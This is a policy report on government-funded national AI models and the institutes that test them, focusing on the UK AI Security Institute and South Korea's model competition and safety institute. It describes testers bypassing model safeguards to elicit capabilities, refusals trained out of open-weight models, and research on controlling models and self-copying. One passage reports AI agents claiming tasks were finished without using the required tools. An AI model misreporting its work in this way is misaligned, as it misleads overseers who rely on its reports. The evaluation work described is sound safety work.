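# National AI Model Programmes and Governments' Capacity to Test Them

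## National AI models and the government bodies that test AI

A national model, or sovereign model, is an AI model that a government funds, commissions or owns to depend less on foreign providers. One example is South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built with the help of grants from the Ministry of Science and ICT. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the model's size as 519 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves). Anyone may download the model, alter it and sell services that run on it.

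Someone in the South Korean government should then be able to say what the model can do. Officials can fairly easily test how well it writes Korean. It is much harder to test whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers, or give someone more help towards making a biological weapon than a search engine would, because this takes specialists and secure facilities that few ministries have. Since 2023 several governments have set up separate bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, to study and test advanced AI, but far more governments fund models.

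### How a government comes by a model

Training a model from scratch is the expensive way to build one. Developers start with random parameters and adjust them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts it well. The result is a base model, which others can train further for a new language or purpose. Developers measure the scale of training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Some laws impose duties above a compute threshold, such as the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations. To train A.X K1, the consortium used 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days, on some ten trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

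Fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing base model on local material, costs far less. The base is usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT are all based on Llama, a model family from the American company Meta, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post in Consensus Drift, the newsletter of Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index. The United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model could already do most of what the fine-tuned model can do, so a government that does not know what Llama can do will not know what its own Llama-based model can do. The extra training can also weaken the refusals that the original developer built in.

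Either kind of work can go to a domestic firm. SK Telecom obtained its own chips and the state added money, so the company has most of the knowledge about the model. How much the ministry learns depends on what the grant requires the company to hand over.

Governments give several reasons for wanting national AI models. CNAS lists security, the economy, local language and culture, and a fear of growing dependence on the United States or China. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add influence over international AI rules. They also argue that almost no country can be independent at every level, since minerals, chips, networks and talent all pass through a few choke points, and they warn that governments could lose public money on systems that underperform foreign ones. The cultural motive gives a government an immediate reason to measure how well its model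 handles the national language, while the others give it at most an indirect reason to test how the model might help an attacker.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by August 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of these, 41 were new in the first half of 2026. India had the most projects, with 11, while 40 percent of the countries were backing just one.

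These totals include infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers (59 percent of projects), models (32 percent) and national datasets (the rest). The methodology note, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three criteria for including a project. The government must have signed a document such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and contributed resources such as money, land or computing time. It must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. Its contribution must be worth at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. Where a government publishes no budget, the CNAS researchers judge whether the contribution is large enough from the hardware, the size of the model and similar evidence.

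The CNAS index excludes the United States and China, purchases of off-the-shelf commercial AI, and anything from before December 2022. It also excludes regulatory schemes that involve no investment in technology, so it measures building and has no matching figure for testing. Each project counts as one entry whatever its cost, from a $250,000 fine-tuning project to Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments disclose, though the disclosed totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

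CNAS gives two different figures for the share of models trained from scratch. Its August commentary puts the share at about 40 percent of all model projects, while its database lists 21 of roughly 63, or a third. The figures most likely differ because some projects do not disclose how they made their models. In data from January 2026, Consensus Drift reports 17 projects as purely from scratch, which was 34 percent of the 50 model projects then in the index and just over 42 percent of the 40 that disclosed a method.

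CNAS is unambiguous in its other finding that all of the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at the time, and a sub-frontier model is clearly less capable. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability (A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion at a time), but a fortyfold gap is hard to dismiss. Sub-frontier models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned model now translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

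Most of the projects that disclose a base model are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Of the 25 projects that name a base model, 14 use Llama. Chinese base models were almost absent before 2025, but projects in six countries now use them.

In the January data, developers had released or promised to release the weights of 43 of the 50 models. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a test meant to influence the decision to publish has to happen first. Evaluation by outsiders before a model becomes public is called pre-release testing.

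### Institutes and regulators

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed early in 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes them as publicly funded research institutions with three functions: research, testing, and guidance for government and industry. The statement that governments signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, however, refers to bodies that facilitate "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance", so a government can have a safety institute that has never tested a model.

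A regulator can demand documents, order a company to change a product, and punish a refusal, powers that a government institute that tests AI normally lacks. Germany explicitly separated the two roles on 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to create an institute with a purely non-regulatory mandate and left enforcement to the EU's AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Interest groups had argued for the separation, saying that developers would cooperate more openly with a body that could not fine them.

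That openness has a drawback. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the British institute can identify a dangerous ability but cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit a model for another test. Most government evaluation bodies have no stronger legal powers. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to soften its criticism. The EU is an exception to this division because its AI Office both enforces the AI Act and represents the EU among the safety institutes.

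This difficulty arises with models that belong to private and mostly foreign companies. A government that pays for a national model can write testing into the grant before any work begins, without a new law, though it may still lack anyone competent to run the test.

### Ordinary safety tests and dangerous-capability evaluation

Developers and officials use the word "safety" for two different kinds of test, the more common of which checks whether a model refuses abusive requests, repeats stereotypes or leaks private data. National models do not always get even these checks. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports that many projects have neglected serious vulnerabilities because they concentrated on local language and culture, and it lists a 2023 model from AI Sweden among those with no documented safety measures. Other developers published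 safety work with a release, but it is unclear whether they carried it over to later versions.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with grave harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Refusals can hide this ability. If a model declines ninety of a hundred questions about cultivating a pathogen, it gets a low score, but the tester learns a good deal about its safeguards and almost nothing about its knowledge. This matters even more for open-weight models, because users can often train the refusals away.

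In capability elicitation, the tester switches off the model's safeguards or finds a way round them, then adjusts the instructions and settings until the model performs as well as it can. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of safety institutes, describes how to do this reliably. The tester sets aside two to five questions for trial and error, tunes the prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the question set, and reports only the score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which must stay unseen until the end. Without that split, a high score may only mean that the prompts fit those particular questions.

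Estimating the harm a model could do takes more than a sound test score. Testers also need to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with the tools they already have. If a model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, but novices do the task just as well with only an internet connection, the uplift is close to zero. To measure uplift, testers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and others only the usual tools, and compare the results. This takes much more work than running a question set.

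### The International Network

The safety institutes have had a common network since 2024. It began with the Seoul statement. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. All of them except Germany and Italy joined the network, and in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would be the tenth and last member. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair, and its membership has not changed since.

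Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025, when it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American aims in the Network now include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre.

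Since then, the members have worked on evaluation methods. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, among them that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and test in different languages, since safeguards may work differently from one language to another. The last point is directly relevant to national models. In July, after a meeting in Seoul, they published a full guide. It gives new institutes sensible instructions for running existing tests that a computer can mark, including checking whether a model has seen the questions in training. It does not cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), tests of AI agents, assessment by subject experts or uplift studies, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. It therefore leaves out much of what a dangerous-capability evaluation requires. The members present the guide as a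 first step, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives agents as the next priority.

A member therefore gets shared methods, colleagues to consult and a part in occasional joint tests. It does not get access to companies' unreleased models, which individual institutes have to negotiate for themselves. It also should not count on getting the most sensitive test material. In its contribution to the series, the Canadian institute favours openness in general but argues for withholding datasets on weapons and cyberattacks. The Network's published aims do not include giving members staff, money or legal power.

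The Network's standing has nonetheless grown. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that recognises the Network's role in making evaluation results comparable between countries. Five of the nine governments, including Bahrain, are not members of the Network, according to the list of signatories in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

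### Builders and members

Many of the states that pay for models are not members of the Network. The examples below are all projects that CNAS or Chavez describes.

| State | National model | How developers made it | Seat in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1 | From scratch | Yes |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | On Qwen (China) | Yes |
| Germany | SOOFI | From scratch | Through the EU only |
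| Greece | Krikri | On Llama (US) | Through the EU only |
| Switzerland | Apertus | From scratch | No |
| India | BharatGen | From scratch | No |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | On Qwen (China) | No |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | On Llama (US) | No |
| Chile | Latam-GPT | On Llama (US) | No |

Nine of the ten members are countries, and the index excludes one of them, the United States, so at most eight of the 67 countries with sovereign AI projects have their own seat. Even if all 26 other EU states are in the index and are counted as represented by the EU's seat, at least 33 countries are unrepresented. That figure includes countries that are building only data centres, so it overstates the number with a model to test.

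Some countries without a seat do have an institute. Wählisch lists India among the countries that have established one. Pralle and colleagues report that Germany, which signed at Seoul and then dropped out of the founding group, intends its new institute to join the others.

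## The United Kingdom: a large testing institute and few national models

The UK government opened an institute to test advanced AI in November 2023, two years before it set up a unit to back British AI companies. The institute was first called the AI Safety Institute, and ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's founding document for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that ministers had announced in September 2023, as a shared resource for researchers.

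### Money, staff and computers

The AI Security Institute is due to receive £240 million over the four financial years from 2026-27, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million the institute gives as its yearly funding, so the settlement keeps its funding about level before inflation. The £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that the department planned to spend on research and development over the same period.

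The institute will get more money, though it is hard to tell how much. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives one figure for all three. If a fifth of the £500 million went to the institute, its four-year settlement would grow by about 40 percent.

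More than a hundred of the institute's staff are technical, and some of the most senior came from the companies whose models it tests. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By November the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

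*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute pays less than private companies do, but it has attracted good people anyway. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, that this was due to early political support, freedom to operate, and money. According to CEPA's favourable article, published in August 2026, hiring from the laboratories also helped the companies to trust the institute. CEPA reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that former employees do not go easy on their old firms.

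The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Its teams study how much models can help with cyberattacks, how well companies' safeguards hold, whether models behave as their developers intend, and how to control those that don't. Others study models that could copy themselves or do AI research unaided, how AI influences people's opinions, and how society can cope as AI spreads. Its work on chemical and biological risks is the hardest part for another country to copy. Its software is much easier to share, and several other national institutes use Inspect, its free program for running evaluations.

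### From access agreement to findings

Pre-release testing is voluntary and begins with an agreement between the developer and the institute. The developer then lets the institute's staff use the model before the public can, and sometimes also shares information about how it develops its models. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made testing agreements by August 2026. The institute also has a separate memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research.

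The institute's specialists then test what the model can do and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. Their findings depend partly on how much they spend. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A low score from a poorly funded tester may therefore reflect the tester's budget more than the model's ability.

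After testing, the developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses and OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA describes these as flaws that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. That is probably too strong, since a weakness in a safeguard does not prove that the model would have made users more able to build such weapons. Even so, the case is good evidence that pre-release testing can change a product.

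The institute also advises ministers and allied governments. It shares less with the public, and how much it shares varies. When Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release in 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, and within a week it published an assessment of the model's hacking ability. But it publishes most of its results in aggregate. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined results from two years of tests on more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregated results are useful for following the field, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to buy.

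### Seventeen days without access

No law requires companies to show the institute their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described the institute's work as scientific research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* reproduces the exchange.

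The institute's dependence on others became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that one reason was that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason, "Because they're American companies".

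The companies did not object. Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cites Politico (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). This was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), so pressure from Washington may not explain both refusals.

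The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The institute had published its assessment of the first Mythos within a week, so 17 days is long enough to miss a whole pre-release test. The month before, Bradley had told CEPA that the partnership with the American government was "very robust".

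A British law might not have helped much. Cooperation is now voluntary, and Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling AI in the UK. But in September, such a law would have left OpenAI and Anthropic facing opposite demands from the British and American governments, and the American government matters far more to them.

The institute's position at home is not very secure either. It is a directorate, a division inside a ministry, and Andy Burnham abolished that ministry on 21 July 2026, the day after he became prime minister. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026) reports that science went to the business department, digital affairs to the culture department and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Critics feared that nobody would be able to coordinate AI policy across three departments.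 Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that experts were divided. The institute's website still placed it in the abolished department on 30 November, although the Cabinet Office had announced Leung's promotion to vice-chair in September.

### The argument over its purpose

By October a political magazine was asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Some of its critics want the state to have legal powers. Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, had argued a year earlier that testing frontier models was not enough. It called for the authority to audit the hundreds of AI systems already used in hospitals, welfare offices and councils, which officials can inspect only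 if the vendor agrees.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different direction for the institute. They think it has been highly effective but should rely less on early access to models, which it can no longer take for granted. They want it to help build a British industry of testing firms and to research topics such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. They say little about what the institute would lose. Early access probably helps attract good researchers to a job that pays less, and an institute that saw models only after release would have less to offer its staff and other governments.

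The testing institute's defenders cite its record. CEPA quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, describing the testing institute's work as "world-leading", and concludes that London is the best place for an independent appraisal the next time AI causes alarm. CEPA concedes that the testing institute cannot impose decisions and does not cover every risk. Bradley himself doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

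The institute's most important defender is the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that it was a "global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He called for independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also quoted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the institute's directors, who believe, though they are very unsure, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The directors wrote that present methods have "significant limitations", as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports.

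Burnham's answer to the problem of legal power was weaker. On the same day he promised a cyber security law that will make hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines, but he only asked the AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs on the committee, asked whether they would, and said Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were themselves worried and saw a need for intervention. That may be true, but the companies' cooperation would still be voluntary.

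### British plans for a model

In 2026 the government published a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty. About two-thirds of this, £750 million, is for a national supercomputer and British chips. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that MPs had earlier warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. The White House's request in September was a small example of this, though it concerned testing rather than use.

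| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Support for British AI firms |
| AI sovereignty plan | £1.1 billion | Supercomputer, chips and other domestic capacity |
| AI Research Resource | £1 billion | Twenty times more public computing capacity |

These programmes may overlap, so their budgets can't simply be added together. The sovereignty plan alone would spend more than four times the institute's settlement, so even the UK now plans to spend more on building than on testing. The comparison overstates the imbalance, because the institute has priority access to public computers and benefits when the government buys more of them.

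None of this money is yet for a general-purpose model on the scale of South Korea's A.X K1. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that businesses can gain considerable control over their AI through domestic hosting, open-weight models and smaller specialist ones, but that a strategic dependency remains if companies in another country control the most capable models. In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, went further than the government by proposing a British open-weight model.

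The institute's present remit would not oblige it to test such a model. It describes its job as testing leading AI systems, and a first British model would probably be sub-frontier. The closest proposal for filling this gap is Cavanaugh and Camilleri's "sovereign assurance", in which British firms would evaluate models for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The institute would help to write the requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them.

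The institute could do the testing with little difficulty. It has already tested open-weight models, including for a study of how far they lag behind frontier models in carrying out cyberattacks, and it has experience trying to break into simulated networks. It would not need a foreign company's permission or good relations with the White House. The government could also make the test a condition of the grant.

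Testing a British model would make it harder for the institute to stay independent. When it tests an American model, its only stake in the result is keeping its access. If the model were British, ministers would be paying for both the model and its testers, and they could come under pressure to release it on time. A directorate inside a ministry is badly placed to resist that pressure. Certified private firms would be a little further from ministers, but they too would depend on the government for work.

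## South Korea: a state model competition and a small testing institute

South Korea has a well-funded national model project and a testing institute with six technical evaluators, roughly the reverse of the British arrangement. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the project as a competition in June 2025 and chose five teams. It supplies each team with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. After each round, the ministry scores the models and cuts the weakest teams. The project's original aim was a model about 95 percent as capable as the world's best.

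### The competition so far

In January 2026, after the first evaluation, the ministry cut the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then changed its rules and held an extra selection to fill a vacant place, which drew criticism. The place went to a consortium led by Motif Technologies, a start-up that built its model in about five months with some 30 people and 700 GPUs.

Four teams entered the second round: SK Telecom with A.X K2 (the successor to A.X K1), LG AI Research with K-EXAONE 2.0, Upstage with Solar Open2 and Motif with Motif 3. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Each team had received about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of the year, and the ministry promised the remaining three about 1,000 each for the second half. A third evaluation is due to reduce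 the field to two finalists in February 2027.

All four models are behind the frontier, though closer to it than most national models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of reasoning, coding, knowledge and office work into one score. In early August a preview of Motif 3 scored 44, level with several leading Chinese open-weight models. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.1, and Claude Opus 5 led the index with 60.7. These figures come from 안 (2026), *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*, a column by an adjunct professor at Sejong University who read all four teams' technical reports. He puts the Korean models at the top of the world's second tier.

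He also found a reason to be careful with developers' own figures. When SK Telecom, LG and Upstage separately ran the same tests on the same foreign models, their results agreed to within about a point. But on one hard reasoning test, SK Telecom measured GLM-5.1 at 28, while its developer, Z.ai, had published 31. That is only one case, but the Korean teams' reports also include safety benchmarks that the teams designed themselves, and nobody outside the teams has repeated those measurements.

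### Why the ministry cut Motif

The second round was scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users. The ministry published the best and average scores for each part (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

| Part | Points | Who or what judged | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Nine international tests | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
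| Government benchmark | 15 | Tests in seven areas | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Experts | 35 | Ten outside experts | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Professional users | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| Public | 10 | 185 members of the public | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

Motif 3's final index score was 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said this was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Motif still came last overall, and it filed an objection asking for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons, and whether users had known whose model they were trying. The company said it wanted openness and was not trying to re-enter the competition (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

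Motif also complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The published figures roughly fit a conversion in which the ministry took a quarter of each index score, turning Motif's 47 into 11.75 and LG's 31 into 7.75. No model in the world scores near 100, so this method leaves much of the 25 points out of reach and narrows the gaps between teams. If the ministry had given full marks for matching the world's best model, Motif's lead over LG would have been about 6.6 points.

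A different scoring formula might still have eliminated Motif. The gap between first and last place was 5 points in the user tests and 2.4 points among the experts, so a team that did badly in both could lose more than seven points. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that Motif had done less well on usability. The ministry said it had agreed the weights with the competitors beforehand. Because it never released full scores, outsiders can't check whether a different formula would have changed the result. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, conceded that the government needed to ask whether a system it had set up a year and a half earlier was still valid. In October, the three winners were still the only competitors.

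The decision also left the ministry with less leverage over safety testing, because the most capable Korean model on the independent index now belongs to a company that has left the project.

### How much safety counted

Safety counted for very little of the score. It was one of seven areas in the government benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), along with mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the seven areas carried equal weight, safety was worth about two points out of 100. The benchmark also hardly affected the ranking, because the teams' results on it were so close. SK Telecom, in first place, beat the average of the other three by less than half a point.

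The experts may have considered safety too, since the ministry praised LG's model for its reliability and risk management. But safety was not one of their three headings, which were development strategy and technology, results and plans, and the model's wider impact. They also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence from foreign technology. The published criteria set no such minimum for safety, so a team could in principle have advanced with a poor safety result and a good mathematics result.

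Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, says the institute carried out separate safety evaluations for the project, in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Kim does not say what the institute found, or whether a team could have lost its place because of a bad result.

### Six evaluators and 42 models

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its evaluation office has seven people. One deals with law and standards, and the other six test whether a model could help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information and whether users can bypass its safeguards. Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, obtained these figures from the ministry and the institute, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전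 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

The office has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud provider. Such servers usually hold eight GPUs each, which would give the office about forty, while each team in the competition is getting about 1,000. Lee's office argued that five servers were too few to properly test models with a trillion or more parameters.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, Lee contrasted the six evaluators with 200 people doing such work in Britain, according to 정 (2026), *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 200 are the whole staff of the British institute and the six are part of one Korean office, though the British institute does have more than a hundred technical staff.

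Between January 2025 and April 2026 the Korean institute evaluated 42 models from South Korea and abroad, or about one every twelve days. That is enough time to run automated question sets but not to recruit people for an uplift study. In May 2026 the institute published a list of the models and the tests it had run on them, but not the results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports a suspicion in the industry that officials were reluctant to show how far the national models lagged behind foreign ones.

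Kim has since promised to publish nearly everything unless the company refuses. The first detailed report, published in June, covered a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak data. Some agents that were good at their tasks still handled sensitive information badly, and some reported jobs as finished without having used the tools those jobs required. The report identifies the models only by letter, so buyers can't use it to choose between them.

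### The Kanana evaluation

The institute has published results for one Korean model under its real name, Kanana Essence 1.5 from Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. It ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, and the ministry announced the results on 29 December 2025. Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, from the French company Mistral AI, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The ministry said the exercise was meant to build the country's ability to test advanced AI with its own tools.

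The test was a reasonable first exercise, but it did not evaluate dangerous capabilities. Safety benchmarks reward safe answers, so Kanana could have scored well by refusing dangerous questions. Its scores therefore don't show how much it could help an attacker. The comparison was also easy, since both foreign models date from 2024 and were well behind the frontier by the end of 2025.

The ministry has used this evaluation to defend its record. Money Today's *[Exclusive\] Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that none of the 42 evaluations took place before a model's release. In reply, the ministry said that governments very rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results. It counted two cases in Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none in Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia.

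The ministry has a point about openness, since the British institute also publishes most of its results in aggregate. But Money Today had asked about testing before release, which publishing results afterwards does not address. The ministry's count also looks too low. The British institute published an assessment of Claude Mythos's hacking ability in 2026, and Money Today describes a British report on an OpenAI model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

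### Access to unreleased models

Anthropic did not give South Korea early access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, although the British institute had it. South Korea was also not part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. Lee Haemin, an opposition lawmaker, asked how a country that wanted to be one of the world's top three AI powers had been left out. Ryu replied that the ministry was exploring whether it could join, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science Committee Calls for Strategic Response to 'Mythos Shock'*.

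Since then the government has signed agreements with the three leading American developers. The ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and the institute signed with OpenAI in June. As 이 describes them, the agreements cover shared methods, Korean-language tests, attempts to break agents' safeguards and information about cyber threats. None of these is a promise of access before release. In November Kim still named access to models as the main problem ahead. He said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, and that South Korea would have to get access through diplomacy and new rules.

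Kim also said that the institute had taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI. This need not contradict the ministry, because checking a service before launch is different from testing an unreleased model.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

Money Today found no legal channel in South Korea for inspecting a model before release. The AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, does require developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to report to the ministry. But developers do the assessments themselves, and this duty does not require them to give the institute their models.

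The national models are also too small for this duty to apply. When the Act took effect, its decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. With 1,000 B200 chips running at a third of their peak speed, a team would need about four years to reach the threshold.

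Other provisions of the Act apply to "high-impact" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, medicine and education, whatever the size of the model. Eight NIA employees work on these rules, and all eight also have other jobs (최, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*). The head of the agency said he would consider hiring more.

Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the Act to make the institute independent of ETRI, with its own budget and control over hiring. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted a framework for future AI laws that gives the Basic Act priority (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). An amendment therefore looks like the most natural way to give the institute a right to test models early.

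### A ratio of 224 to 1

Another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, obtained a breakdown of the ministry's 2027 AI budget plan. Of 9.43 trillion won, the ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion won on performance and infrastructure, covering model development, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports this as a 224-fold gap.

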